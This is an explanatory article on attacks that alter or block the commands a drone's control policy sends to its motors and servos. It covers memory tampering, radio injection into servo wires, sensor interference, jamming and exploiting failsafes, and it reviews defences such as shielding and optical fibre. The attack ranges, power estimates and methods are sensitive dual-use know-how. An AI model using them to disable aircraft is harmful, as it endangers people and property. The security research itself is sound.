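# Attacks that alter the commands a control policy executes

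## Where commands can be altered between a policy and its motors

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from its measurements. A drone's policy takes in an estimate of position, tilt and speed, hundreds of times a second in some designs, and outputs a command for the motors. Engineers may write the policy by hand or train it from experience. Its output is a set of numbers, which pass through memory, wiring and sometimes a radio link before reaching an *actuator*, a part such as a motor or servo that turns commands into motion.

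An adversary who can alter commands between the policy and the actuators doesn't need to deceive or break into the policy. The policy issues one command, the *intended action*, and the actuators carry out a different one, the *executed action*. *Action perturbation* means any change an adversary makes to a command after the policy has issued it, by adding to it, replacing it or blocking it. Some work on drones calls this an "action-space attack". Control theorists often call it "false data injection", which also covers tampering with sensor data.

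### One command's way around the loop

The documentation of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, describes the usual path from sensors to motors. An *estimator* combines sensor readings into an estimate of the drone's state. A controller compares that estimate with the desired state and issues a correction. A *mixer* turns a general command, such as "turn right", into a separate command for each motor. The propellers speed up or slow down, the drone moves, and the sensors measure the new motion, which starts the loop again.

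A learned policy can replace most of this chain. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) describes flying a 1.2 kg quadcopter with a small neural network that replaced every controller from position down to the mixer. PX4's *Neural Networks* lists the 15 numbers that such a network takes as input, which give the distance to the goal and the drone's orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity. The network outputs four numbers, one per motor. On the quadcopter, the network ran each time a new angular-velocity estimate arrived, 650 times a second, and each pass took about 138 microseconds. This left well over a millisecond in each cycle after the network had computed its command.

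During that time the command sits in memory. Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, point out an asymmetry here. A finished policy no longer changes, so it can live in read-only memory, but the flight computer recomputes the commands at every step and must keep them somewhere writable. PX4's modules exchange their messages through shared memory, and its whole middleware runs in a single address space, so no memory boundary stands between one module and another's data. (The documentation adds that developers could separate the modules with little effort.)

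The flight computer sends each command to the motor controller as an electrical signal. PX4 can send it by *pulse-width modulation* (PWM), which encodes the command in the length of a pulse, or over a digital bus. A PWM wire carries signals only to the motor controller, while some digital buses also let the controller send data back, which might allow the flight computer to detect what command arrived.

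An adversary could interfere at any of these places, but only some of them count as action perturbation:

| Place in the loop | What the adversary changes | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and the wires leading from them | The readings behind the policy's input | Observation attack |
| Training data, before the flight | The policy itself | Training attack |
| Flight computer's memory | The stored command | Action perturbation |
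| Radio link, if the policy runs elsewhere | The command in transit | Action perturbation |
| Signal wires to motors and servos | The pulses that encode the command | Action perturbation |
| Motors, airframe, surrounding air | The effect of a command that arrived intact | Physical attack |

### States, actions and rewards

Hegre and colleagues trained their network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and is scored on the results. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) define the standard terms in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. The *state* is the full condition of the machine and its surroundings at one moment. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the policy, perhaps with errors. The *action* is the command, and the *reward* is a number that scores the step. A *transition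 function* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For a drone, this function is the physics.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The quadcopter's reward depended on errors in position and orientation, on speed, on the size of each command, and on how much each command differed from earlier ones. It had no term for commands that someone changes on their way to the motors.

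Only action perturbation makes the executed action differ from the intended one. In an observation attack, the policy receives a false observation and issues a command that suits it, so the intended and executed actions agree but are both wrong for the real situation. The two also agree after a training attack, because the policy itself issues the bad command. In *BADControl*, for example, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues poison the operational data behind a low-level controller so that a later trigger, such as a particular driving manoeuvre, activates the planted weakness. In a physical attack, such as a shove to the airframe, the actuators carry out the policy's command exactly, but the disturbance changes the result.

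Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose policy commands a steering angle of α but whose wheels turn to α + ε. They classify this as altered dynamics, along with attacks that move other vehicles, because the same command in the same state now leads to a different next state. They also note that an adversary who can only alter commands can produce fewer kinds of change than one who can rewrite the environment. Altering the car's steering commands cannot put a lorry in the next lane, for example.

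### Three things called radio interference

News reports and even technical papers use "radio interference" or "jamming" for attacks that strike different rows of the table above.

*Link jamming* uses radio noise to block messages to and from a drone. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) treats it as a cyber-threat that leads to denial of service, meaning that a system becomes unavailable. Whether link jamming alters commands in the sense used here depends on where the policy runs. If a computer on the ground computes the motor commands and sends them by radio, jamming blocks them. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) found that a jammer that learns when to jam can make a simulated quadrotor fail this way. If the policy runs on board, jamming blocks new waypoints or a pilot's orders, but the policy can still read the sensors and command the motors.

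Radio energy can also corrupt sensor data on its way to the flight controller. Jang, Cho and colleagues used electromagnetic signals to distort communication between a drone's control board and its inertial measurement unit, the sensor package that tracks rotation and acceleration. The attack immediately paralysed real drones, whatever make of sensor they carried. This is an observation attack, because the controller responded to corrupted data and the motors presumably executed the commands it sent.

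The last possibility is *false signals in actuator wiring*. A servo's wire can pick up radio energy, and the servo may respond to the induced voltage as if it were a command. Dayanıklı, Sinha and colleagues studied this case in *Physical-Layer Attacks Against Pulse Width Modulation-Controlled Actuators* (2022). Rahman and Akkaya note in *ConFIDe* that such research has produced unauthorised manoeuvres and crashes. The interference alters the command directly, even when the policy is on board and no message travels by radio.

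*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) groups sensor and actuator attacks together because both open a gap between a physical quantity and its digital version. This grouping makes sense for designing shielding, but the two kinds of attack look different in a flight log after a crash. Corrupted sensor data leaves strange readings and commands that fit them, while injection into a servo wire leaves sensible commands that the aircraft did not follow. Link jamming leaves a gap in the messages received. These attacks also need different remedies. For instance, encrypting the radio link does not protect a servo wire.

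### Adding, scaling, replacing, blocking

Write u for the intended action and ũ for the executed one. The form that researchers analyse most is additive:

ũ = u + d, with |d| ≤ ε

The number ε caps the size of the change and is one kind of *attack budget*. A drone has several commands at once, so u and d are lists of numbers. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of the control literature, adds a switch for each channel, set to 1 if the adversary can reach it and to 0 otherwise. The kind of damage depends on which channel the adversary alters. In the drone that Salehi and Pattabiraman model, a bias on pitch or roll pushes the aircraft forward or sideways, while tampering with thrust or the overall speed setting sends it up, down or past its destination.

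A *proportional* alteration multiplies the command by a factor c, so ũ = c·u. With c = 0.5, every correction arrives at half strength, much as if the motor had weakened, and with c = −1, every correction pushes in the wrong direction. A *replacement* alteration substitutes a value v that the adversary chooses, so ũ = v.

An attacker who *blocks* a command doesn't replace it, so the outcome depends on what the actuator does when no command arrives. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two simplest designs. A *zero-input* actuator applies zero, while a *hold-input* (or hold-last) actuator keeps applying the last command it received.

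In principle, the additive form can express all of these. A held command, for example, is u + d, where d is the old command minus the new one. But this d has no fixed bound and grows as the machine drifts and the intended command moves away from the old one, so a guarantee that assumes |d| ≤ ε may not apply to a blocked link.

### A worked example

One number is enough to show how much the form matters. Let x be a machine's deviation from where it should be, and let u be the command:

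x_next = 1.2x + u

With no command, x grows by a fifth at each step, so the plant (the system under control) is unstable. A quadrotor and a broomstick balanced on a palm are unstable in the same sense. The policy u = −0.7x gives x_next = 0.5x, so the deviation halves at each step if every command is intact. In this example, x starts at 0.1, and reaching 1 or −1 counts as a crash.

Suppose the adversary adds a constant 0.1 to every command. Then x_next = 0.5x + 0.1, and x climbs through 0.15 and 0.175 towards 0.2, where the halving removes exactly what the bias adds. No other sequence of changes within ±0.1 produces a larger error, because if x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, then half of x plus a change of at most 0.1 in either direction lies there too. The adversary can therefore cause a lasting error but not a crash.

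If the adversary instead replaces every command with zero, the first command changes by only 0.07, less than the bias changed it. But x then grows unopposed and passes 1 after 13 steps.

Blocking commands drives x away from zero faster with a hold-last actuator. Suppose the last command to get through is −0.07, which is correct for x = 0.1. The first step lowers x to 0.05, as the policy intended. The actuator then repeats the command, which takes x past zero to −0.01. From there, the stale command and the plant's own growth both push x further below zero, and after 10 steps x is below −1.

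How much of this is the plant's doing? Take a stable plant, x_next = 0.8x + u, and give it the gentler policy u = −0.3x. The deviation again halves at each step, so with intact commands nobody could tell the two systems apart by watching x. Under attack they separate:

| Alteration | Unstable plant (1.2x + u) | Stable plant (0.8x + u) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Settles at 0 | Settles at 0 |
| Constant bias of 0.1 | Settles at 0.2 | Settles at 0.2 |
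| Commands at half strength | Settles at 0, more slowly | Settles at 0, more slowly |
| Commands reversed in sign | Passes 1 after 4 steps | Passes 1 after 25 steps |
| Commands replaced by zero | Passes 1 after 13 steps | Settles at 0 |
| Last command held | Below −1 after 10 steps | Settles at −0.15 |

The size of a change to the command does not, by itself, reliably predict the harm it does. On the unstable plant, a bias does less harm than blocking, even though the bias is initially larger than the command that blocking sets to zero. Blocking is dangerous on that plant but nearly harmless on the stable one. Reversal makes both plants fail because the policy's corrections then make the deviation grow.

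Schenato studied commands that go missing at random and found that neither holding nor zeroing is better in general, even for plants whose state is a single number. Holding seems reasonable because the right command now is probably similar to the last one, while zeroing makes sense near the resting point, where the right command is close to zero. Schenato also showed that an unstable plant has a critical loss rate beyond which no linear policy can stabilise it. For the plant above, that rate is 1/1.2², or about 69 per cent of commands, with either design. This figure applies to random losses, but an adversary who chooses when to block commands can concentrate the losses in one unbroken run.

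The example leaves out the limit on how hard real actuators can push. Suppose the command can never exceed 0.1 in either direction. Without correction, x grows by a fifth each step, so at x = 0.5 the growth equals the strongest possible correction. Beyond that point, the machine cannot recover even if every later command arrives intact. Zeroed commands take x past 0.5 in nine steps, so an attack can end well before the crash it causes.

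### What to ask of an attack

Reported attacks on commands differ so much that a success rate means little without details of the set-up. The most basic detail is what the adversary can access: one channel or all of them, stored values or a signal on a wire, commands only or sensor data as well. More access can also help the adversary hide the attack. In *Quantifying Security*'s model of a 14-node power network, an adversary who attacks one generator has to corrupt between two and six further actuators, depending on the generator, to leave no trace in the operator's measurements.

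Attacks also differ in what the adversary knows. Schott and colleagues call an attack *white-box* when the adversary has access to the policy's internals and *black-box* when it must work from the policy's visible behaviour. Control theorists commonly go further and assume an adversary who knows the plant, the controller, the detector and the alarm threshold. *Quantifying Security* defends this assumption as a worst-case benchmark but grants that it may not fit every practical scenario. A defence that withstands such an adversary is more convincing than an attack that works only with such knowledge. Blocking the commands in the worked example required no knowledge of the policy.

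The attack budget should specify how large each change may be, how many changes are allowed and how long they may go on. Under a cap on size alone, the zeroed commands above would count as milder than the bias at the first step. A cap on duration would have to be shorter than nine steps to protect the machine with the weak actuator.

To detect altered commands, operators usually monitor a residual, the difference between what the sensors report and what a model predicts from the intended commands, and raise an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. *Quantifying Security* defines a stealthy attack as one that keeps the score at or below that threshold. Its example is a chain of seven water tanks in which the operator measures tank 1 but cares about the level in tank 6. The adversary alters the inflow command. A tenth of the altered flow goes to tank 1 and the rest to tank 2, which has no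 sensor and feeds tank 6. The measured level stays within bounds and no alarm sounds, but the level in tank 6 drifts well away from its target. A sensor on tank 6 might have detected this attack. If the adversary can also rewrite the sensor readings and knows the system exactly, however, the combined attack is provably undetectable.

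## Radio waves that overwrite an aircraft's servo signals

Commands often travel the last stretch to a servo over plain copper wire, and the servo cannot check where its signal came from. An actuator only converts one form of energy into another, as *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) points out, so it responds to any signal it receives. A false signal could open a smart lock, for example. Dayanıklı and colleagues used radio waves to inject false signals into a fixed-wing drone and move its control surfaces while it flew. Dayanıklı's doctoral dissertation, *Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Cyber–Physical Systems* (2021), describes the experiments at length.

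The attack uses *intentional electromagnetic interference*, aiming radio-frequency energy at a device to induce false voltages in its circuits. Unlike link jamming, it also works against an aircraft that steers itself.

### How a pulse encodes an angle

A fixed-wing aircraft rolls by means of its ailerons, hinged flaps on the wings that move in opposite directions. On the drone in these experiments, servos turned the ailerons, and the autopilot told the servos where to turn by pulse-width modulation (PWM), with one pulse every 20 milliseconds. A pulse of 1 ms meant 45° one way, 1.5 ms meant the centre and 2 ms meant 45° the other way. For a pulse of w milliseconds,

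angle = 90° × (w − 1.5)

An error of 0.1 ms therefore turns the servo by 9°. Propeller motors often take the same kind of signal, where a 1 ms pulse means stop and a 2 ms pulse means full speed. Each motor has an *electronic speed controller* (ESC) that converts the pulse length into current.

A servo could measure a pulse by averaging the voltage or by timing the interval between the voltage's rise and fall. The difference matters to an attacker because a brief disturbance hardly changes an average. Dayanıklı applied a steady voltage to one servo and it did not respond, which ruled out averaging. The next test added a short dip 1.5 ms into a 2 ms pulse. The servo registered the dip as the end of the pulse and turned to the centre.

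### Why the wire acts as an antenna

When the magnetic field through a loop of wire changes, it induces a voltage around the loop. This is Faraday's law, V = −dΦ/dt, where Φ is the magnetic flux, the amount of field that passes through the loop. A servo's signal and ground wires form a long, very thin loop between the autopilot and the servo. An oscillating magnetic field nearby therefore induces a voltage in the wires, even though they weren't designed to act as a receiver.

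The loop catches very little of that field. Dayanıklı calculated that the aileron cable would capture about one part in 4,000 of the flux from an antenna one metre away. Resonance makes up for some of this. A cable has natural frequencies, set mostly by its length, at which a weak field can build up a larger signal. To exploit resonance, an adversary needs some knowledge of the aircraft's wiring but none of its control policy.

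The servo receives the sum of the autopilot's signal and the induced voltage. Its input circuit reads voltages above one threshold as "high" and voltages below another as "low". If the interference pushes the sum across one of these thresholds, the circuit registers the start or end of a pulse that the autopilot never sent.

Overwriting a servo signal takes an induced voltage about as large as the signal itself. A few tenths of a volt can be enough to spoil an analogue sensor's reading, so attacks on actuators generally need more power than attacks on sensors. But a false servo signal produces motion directly, without passing through a controller first. An autopilot may be able to discard a bad sensor reading by checking it against others. If a false signal moves an aileron the wrong way, the autopilot can detect the roll and order a correction, but the correction travels over the same wire,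 where the attacker can overwrite it too.

### Blocked and controlled servos on the ground

Dayanıklı developed several forms of interference, two of which were later tested in flight. "Block" drowns out the autopilot's pulses so that the servo can no longer detect where they begin and end. "Full Control" is a replacement attack. It imposes pulses whose length the attacker chooses, and the servo turns to the corresponding angle.

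The team first fed the interference into the servo line through a cable, which removed the uncertainties of an antenna. Block disabled all seven servo models, from three makers, but they failed in different ways. The E-flite and HiTec servos locked at their last angle, which makes them hold-last actuators under attack. The Futaba servos went limp, and an outside force could turn them, which is neither holding nor zeroing. On an aircraft, the airflow would presumably help determine where a limp surface ends up.

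Taking control was harder. Dayanıklı and colleagues report that they could steer only the Futaba and HiTec servos, while the E-flite models locked. Dayanıklı suspects that the makers added locking to guard against noisy signals. But locking can't be a dependable defence against takeover, because the HiTec servo, which they could steer, also locks when its pulses are out of range.

For the radiated tests, the team put an antenna under the left wing of a model Cessna with a 2.1 m wingspan. Both ailerons shared one signal, so the team measured the servo angle on the right wing, away from the interference. Block worked from up to 50 cm. The ailerons stayed at neutral for 15 seconds while the ground controller commanded neutral, left and right in turn, and they responded again as soon as the interference stopped. Full Control worked from 25 cm. While the autopilot kept commanding neutral, the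 ailerons stepped through a series of angles the attacker had set, then back the other way. The shorter range makes sense because Full Control has to produce a signal that passes for a real pulse, while Block only has to hide one. Even at these distances, success depended heavily on where the antenna pointed and where the cables lay.

### Two flights

In the flight tests, the drone carried the radio attack equipment on a carbon-fibre frame, with the antenna 15 cm from the fuselage. The equipment made up 1.4 kg of the total 6 kg, and the drone's own autopilot switched it on at a command from the ground controller. The flights therefore tested what happens to an aircraft once its servos stop following its commands, but not whether anyone could attack a passing aircraft this way.

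During the Block flight, the pilot was varying the roll command continuously, and the ailerons happened to be at 32° when the interference locked them in place. The drone kept rolling even though the autopilot commanded the ailerons the other way. When the team switched the interference off after 2.4 seconds, the drone had rolled to 150°, nearly upside down, and lost 10 m of height. The ailerons responded to commands again, but the drone kept falling and crashed before the autopilot could right it.

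The Full Control attack began in straight flight. The ailerons immediately moved to −36°, and the autopilot's opposing command again had no effect. When the attack ended after 1.7 seconds, the drone was fully inverted. This time the autopilot completed the roll instead of reversing it, and the drone recovered after losing about 10 m of altitude.

The cruder attack, Block, destroyed the aircraft, while the more capable one did not. With only one flight described for each, we can't conclude much about which is worse. The Block attack lasted longer, and its outcome depended heavily on where it froze the ailerons. If they had been near neutral, the drone might have flown on for a while. The crash supports a point from the worked example with the weak actuator, that an attack can end before the failure it causes.

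Dayanıklı estimated that a drone chasing an intruder would need an attack range of one to two metres, and calculated the power this would take by combining the indoor results with a simulation of the antenna's field. Blocking the ailerons from 2 m with the same antenna would need about 70 times the power that sufficed at 50 cm. A larger antenna would reduce this to less than 30 times, but the power needed rises steeply for both antennas beyond about 2 m. Dayanıklı suggests that directional antennas could reach further, but did not test any.

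*SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 studies of intentional interference, gives 15 cm as the longest reported range for attacks through magnetic coupling. That agrees with the flight tests but leaves out the 50 cm achieved indoors. Nobody has yet shown this attack from far enough away for one aircraft to follow another safely.

### A multicopter brought down through its sensors

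A multicopter stays level by changing the speeds of its propellers many times a second, not by moving ailerons. This requires constant readings from its motion sensors, which are housed in an inertial measurement unit. In *Paralyzing Drones via EMI Signal Injection on Sensory Communication Channels*, Jang, Cho and colleagues aimed their interference at the data connection between this unit and the flight controller.

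The sensors send their readings as strings of bits, and a separate clock line marks when to read each bit. Interference on either line produces wrong readings. The gyroscope, accelerometer and magnetometer typically share the connection, so the attack corrupts all of them at once and leaves the controller without a reliable motion sensor. In a simulation with the PX4 autopilot software, corrupted gyroscope readings made the controller set two rotors to full speed and the other two to their minimum. A drone hovering at 5.6 m hit the ground in about a second.

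The real drone was home-built and hovered on a frame that let it rotate but kept it from falling. When the interference came from 0.44 m away, and then from 2.4 m, rotors spun erratically, some stopped briefly, and the drone flipped over. Jang and colleagues then checked where the fault had entered. With the rotors off, interference made the rotor commands swing wildly while the pilot's input stayed the same, so the fault was not in the radio receiver. With the drone fastened to a table and the rotors running, the rotors followed the commands. The controller had computed bad commands from bad data, and the motors had carried them out. This was therefore an observation attack, even though the weapon was much like the one used on the servos.

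Commercial hardware was harder to attack. The team tested the Pixhawk 4, a flight-control board for the PX4 software, and a DJI board only on the bench, where the attacks needed 47 and 98 times as much power, respectively, as they did against the hobbyist Arduino boards. The team estimated that reaching such drones from 100 m would take roughly 1,500 to 3,100 times the strongest signal they used in the laboratory. They did no long-range tests, which would have required government permission.

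### Can interference alter a multicopter's motor commands?

Jang and colleagues say the servo attack is not applicable to multicopters because the ESCs in front of the motors prevent distortion of the PWM signal. They present their method as a way around this limit.

The dissertation's tests support only part of this. Dayanıklı connected three ESC models in turn to a brushless motor, the type common on larger drones, and fed interference into the signal line by cable. Full Control never set the motor's speed. Block stopped the motor with every ESC, and it did not restart when the interference ended, because an ESC needs a special starting sequence that no autopilot sends in mid-flight. The aileron servos, by contrast, had recovered at once. A multicopter could therefore be worse off than the Cessna, since losing even one rotor usually brings it down. However, these wired tests do not show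 that a radiated field would get through, and filters on the ESC cables blocked much of the range of interference that the team tried.

*Analysis of High-Power Electromagnetic Pulses Effect on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a small commercial quadcopter in free flight. The team exposed the drone, which was 27 cm across without its propellers, to strong electromagnetic pulses from 5 m away as it hovered outdoors. It tilted forwards or backwards, flipped and crashed. Switching the power off and on restored it, so nothing had burnt out. In separate indoor tests, the team probed the signal lines of two of the four motors and measured induced voltages up to about ten times the normal signal, with different amounts on each line. The team concludes that the pulses distorted the motors' PWM signals unequally, which made the propellers' thrust uneven and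 unbalanced the drone. They saw no obvious loss of the radio link.

If that is right, the drone suffered an action perturbation, and interference can alter a multicopter's motor commands after all. This contradicts Jang and colleagues less than it seems to, because their remark concerns larger drones with ESCs and a method that couples modest power into a servo cable. Lee and colleagues used brief, intense pulses and did not steer the drone. Their drone's motor signal also works differently from a servo's. It repeats every 60 microseconds, over 300 times as often, and stays high almost all the time at full speed, so the motor's speed seems to depend on the share of time that the voltage is on. The drone has no ESC like those in the dissertation, which must recognise a valid pulse between 1 and 2 ms long.

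There is also some reason to doubt that interference on the motor lines fully explains the crash. The outdoor generator fired only a few very short pulses a second, while the motor signal repeats more than 16,000 times a second. Unless each pulse had a lasting effect, it would have corrupted only a tiny fraction of the cycles, which makes a steady tilt hard to explain. A lasting fault in the flight controller's circuits would explain both the tilt and the need to restart. Corrupted sensor data might too, because the drones in both studies tilted and flipped. Lee and colleagues did not record what the controller commanded during the crash, and they list synchronised measurements with controller logs as future work. Such logs would settle this by showing whether the commands were still sensible when the drone tilted.

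Interference disrupted multicopters in two studies and may have altered their motor commands in one. None of this work shows an attacker using radio to set a multicopter's motor speeds the way Full Control set the Cessna's ailerons.

### Protecting the wires

*Metal shielding* was the only remedy that worked in the pulse tests. Lee and colleagues wrapped the whole quadcopter in aluminium foil except for its propellers and antenna, and it kept flying unaffected. Foil on only part of the drone did not protect it. Jang and colleagues found that foil over the sensor and its wires made no difference, because the interference was entering through the controller board, but foil over part of that board kept the readings clean.

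However, a complete metal skin can block the drone's own radio and trap heat, and nearby metal disturbs the magnetometer, which serves as the compass. On a fixed-wing aircraft, the skin would also have to cover moving surfaces, which Dayanıklı considers impractical because of the cost, the weight and the effect on flight. Even small holes for cables weaken a magnetic shield considerably.

Jiang and colleagues rate shielding as a weak defence because an attacker can always increase the power. A shield that cuts the incoming energy by 40 decibels fails against a source 10,000 times as strong. This objection holds for an attacker with unlimited equipment, but the servo attack already needs 70 times the power to work at four times the distance. Needing another 10,000 times as much would probably rule out any transmitter an aircraft could carry. The harder problem is building a shield that performs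 this well on a drone.

*Optical fibre* removes the unintended antenna because it carries the command as light through glass or plastic, where a magnetic field cannot drive a current. Dayanıklı relied on this in the flight tests, where fibres carried the signals that started and stopped the attack and worked without disruption right beside the attack antenna. Each line needs a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, which adds parts and complexity, but an aircraft has only a few actuator signals to protect. Jiang and colleagues rate fibre as highly robust and expensive to design in. The servo still receives its power through copper, and their review includes attacks on servos through power cables.

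*Twisted cables* cost much less. Twisting a signal wire with its return wire turns the loop over every half-turn, so the voltages induced in neighbouring sections largely cancel. The dissertation reports good results with twisted cables on a serial data link, which is a different kind of connection from a servo line. On the quadcopter, neither twisted motor cables nor ferrite beads (small magnetic sleeves that damp interference) prevented the crash. Both are common remedies for interference that affects the two wires of a pair equally. Lee and colleagues believe that the drone's uneven wiring turned much of the pulse into a difference between the wires, which is the form a motor signal takes.

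The same reasoning applies to *circuit-board layout* at a smaller scale. A shorter track, or a thinner board that brings the track closer to its return path, makes a smaller loop for the field to pass through. Dayanıklı supports these measures with calculations and simulations. They cost little in a new design but don't help existing boards or protect the long cable to the wing. Jiang and colleagues note that layout changes have not yet been tested enough in real settings.

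*Immunity testing* exposes a product to standard doses of interference before it goes on sale. Jang and colleagues attribute the greater resistance of the commercial flight boards to such standards, which the hobbyist boards did not have to meet. Where the standards apply, they therefore make an attack harder. But the tests are designed for accidental interference, such as the electrical disturbance from a nearby switch, and an attacker can look for the frequency at which a particular device is weakest. Jiang and colleagues say that compliant devices keep turning out to be vulnerable because manufacturers also have to weigh protection against cost, size and performance.

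Hardware can also make the signal less predictable by varying the interval between pulses. This would disrupt an attack that has to time its dips to the autopilot's pulses, but not Full Control, which overrides the pulses whenever they come.

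## Jamming that keeps new commands from reaching a drone

Radio noise can crash a machine without producing any false commands, because each command suits only the moment when the policy computed it. In the earlier worked example, the unstable plant failed whether its actuator held the last command or applied zero. *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013) describes a jammed machine as a process that evolves under out-of-date control.

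An attacker needs very little to keep new commands from reaching a drone. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) separates suppressive jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, from deceptive jamming, which imitates a legitimate signal. A suppressive jammer only has to be loud enough at the receiver and doesn't have to produce messages that the drone will accept, as a deceptive jammer does.

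### Who keeps the drone level

Jamming affects most drones less than this suggests, because they balance themselves. *Copter Attitude Control*, from the documentation for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, describes the loop that controls a multicopter's tilt. The loop turns the error in angle into a desired rate of rotation, then turns the error in that rate into a motor command. On a Pixhawk board, it runs 400 times a second without sending anything over the radio link.

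Jamming has a different effect when a computer outside the autopilot issues the commands. PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)* describes how an external computer can send anything from a target position to the output of each motor. If it sends a position, PX4 still flies the drone there and keeps it level. If it sends motor outputs, it bypasses PX4's control loops and must stabilise the drone itself. The computer is often on the drone and connected by cable, so jamming the radio doesn't block its commands. If it is on the ground and sends motor outputs, the drone needs the radio link to stay level.

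The external computer must send PX4 a message twice a second to show that it is still connected. If these messages stop for longer than a set time, PX4 stops following that computer's commands and lands or takes some other emergency action. With one of the two supported interfaces, these messages are separate from the commands, and losing only the commands doesn't trigger the emergency action. A jammer would presumably block both if they share a radio. Even so, a check that runs twice a second is slow compared with a stabilising loop that runs hundreds of times a second.

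### What a drone does when the link drops

A *failsafe* is an action the autopilot takes on its own when something goes wrong. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* lists several for a lost link. The drone can hold its position (a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles), fly home, or land where it is. The harsher options are to stop the motors immediately or to shut down all the controllers, which may also release a parachute. By default, most failsafes begin with a short hold, which gives the user time to notice and step in.

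PX4 treats the link as lost only after a timeout, and until then the drone keeps flying on the last known stick position. This resembles a hold-last actuator one level up, because the motors receive fresh commands based on a stale pilot input. A drone that was flying forward when the jamming began stays level and keeps flying forward, and may hit a tree. PX4's documentation says to keep the timeout short for this reason. The hold that follows the timeout can be longer, so that a brief dropout on a long flight doesn't end the mission.

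The available failsafes depend on what else the adversary jams. Flying home requires a valid global position, and the normal landing mode requires at least a local position estimate. A multicopter with neither can only descend. Jamming satellite navigation is an observation attack, but it can leave a drone with worse failsafes when its command link also fails.

An adversary can also exploit a predictable failsafe. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, interviewed a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit jams Russian drones. Some of these drones keep flying when they lose the signal, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable one. The soldiers can keep a drone of the second kind circling until it runs out of fuel by turning the jammer on to make it turn back and off to let it fly forward again.

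The soldiers forge no signals in this attack, and the drone follows its own program throughout. They still gain crude control over it, because they can choose whether it moves forward or back. A drone programmed to land at the first loss of signal would avoid the trap, but it would also let the jammer succeed sooner.

### How few blocked commands can cause a crash

In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues study the more dangerous arrangement, in which the stabilising commands cross the link. They simulated a pendulum that has to stay upright, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. Each machine's actuators keep applying the last command they received until a new one arrives. At each time step, which lasts 0.05 seconds for the pendulum and 0.04 for the others, the adversary either blocks the link or leaves it open.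 A machine counts as crashed when it passes a fixed limit on angle or position.

The team derived a minimum number of steps that an adversary has to block. The derivation uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from safe operation that falls over time when a controller is stabilising the system. Here it is

V(x) = xᵀPx

where x lists the machine's deviations from its resting state and P is a fixed matrix that weights them. For the planar quadrotor, x has six entries: two for position, one for tilt, and the rate of change of each. V₀ is the value of V when the attack begins. V_crit is the smallest value of V at which the machine can reach its crash limit.

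Suppose that the actuators hold the neutral command, the one that would keep the machine at rest if nothing disturbed it. The deviation then evolves without any correction. Let G be the largest factor by which √V can grow in one blocked step. Since V is the square of √V, it grows by at most G² per step, and after N blocked steps

V ≤ V₀ · G²ᴺ

A crash requires V to reach V_crit, so V₀ · G²ᴺ must be at least V_crit. Taking logarithms gives

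N ≥ log(V_crit / V₀) / (2 log G)

Spreading out the blocked steps doesn't help the adversary get below this number, because the team assumes a controller that reduces V whenever a command gets through.

For the quadrotor, G is 1.26 and log(V_crit / V₀) is 2.21, so V has to grow about ninefold to reach V_crit. Each blocked step multiplies V by at most 1.26², or about 1.59. Four steps give a factor of at most 6.4, which is too little, and five give up to 10.1. The formula gives the same result, since 2.21 / (2 × 0.231) is 4.8, which rounds up to 5 steps, or a fifth of a second.

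The team then tested a simple attacker that started immediately and blocked commands for a number of consecutive steps. The controller was a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), the standard linear design, in which the command is a fixed weighted sum of the deviations. The team looked for the shortest run of blocked steps that crashed at least 95 per cent of 100 simulated flights. On the quadrotor, the longest run they tried, 80 steps, crashed only 91 per cent.

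This is consistent with the bound. Fewer than five steps can't be enough, but five may not be enough either. G describes the worst possible deviation in a single step. Most deviations grow more slowly, and one that grows by 26 per cent in this step may grow less in the next. The difference is especially large for a quadrotor. With its thrust frozen at the hovering level, a tilted quadrotor slides sideways faster and faster, but its tilt doesn't increase unless it is already rotating. In contrast, a pendulum's fall speeds up because gravity pulls it over harder the further it leans. Quadrotor flights that start nearly level and nearly still can therefore survive a long blackout, and the 100 flights began from random states.

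The assumption about the neutral command is more doubtful. The formula gives a safe minimum number of blocked steps only if the actuators freeze close to neutral. Haroon and colleagues treat the effect of any other held command as a bounded correction and don't measure it separately, but it can be large. In the earlier worked example of an unstable plant, G is 1.2, x starts at 0.1, and the machine crashes when x reaches 1, so the formula gives a minimum of 13 blocked steps. The attack took exactly 13 when the actuator applied zero, but only nine when the actuator held the last correction of −0.07, because the stale correction pushed the machine toward the crash.

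### A jammer that learns when to transmit

An adversary who watches the drone can choose better moments to jam than the start of the flight. Haroon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose them. At each decision, the network received the drone's state and either let the next command through or blocked the link for one to eight steps. The team rewarded it when V rose, gave it a bonus when the drone crashed, and penalized it for heavy jamming. They set the crash bonus at 100 because 1,000, the crash penalty used to train the controllers, would have made the jamming penalty negligible.

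On each machine, the jammer was tested against the LQR controller, which updates its command at every step, and three learned controllers. The learned controllers were *self-triggered*, meaning that they decide with each command how long to wait before sending the next, which reduces radio traffic. A run-time monitor replaced their commands with LQR's when it predicted danger, but during a jam the replacements couldn't reach the actuators either.

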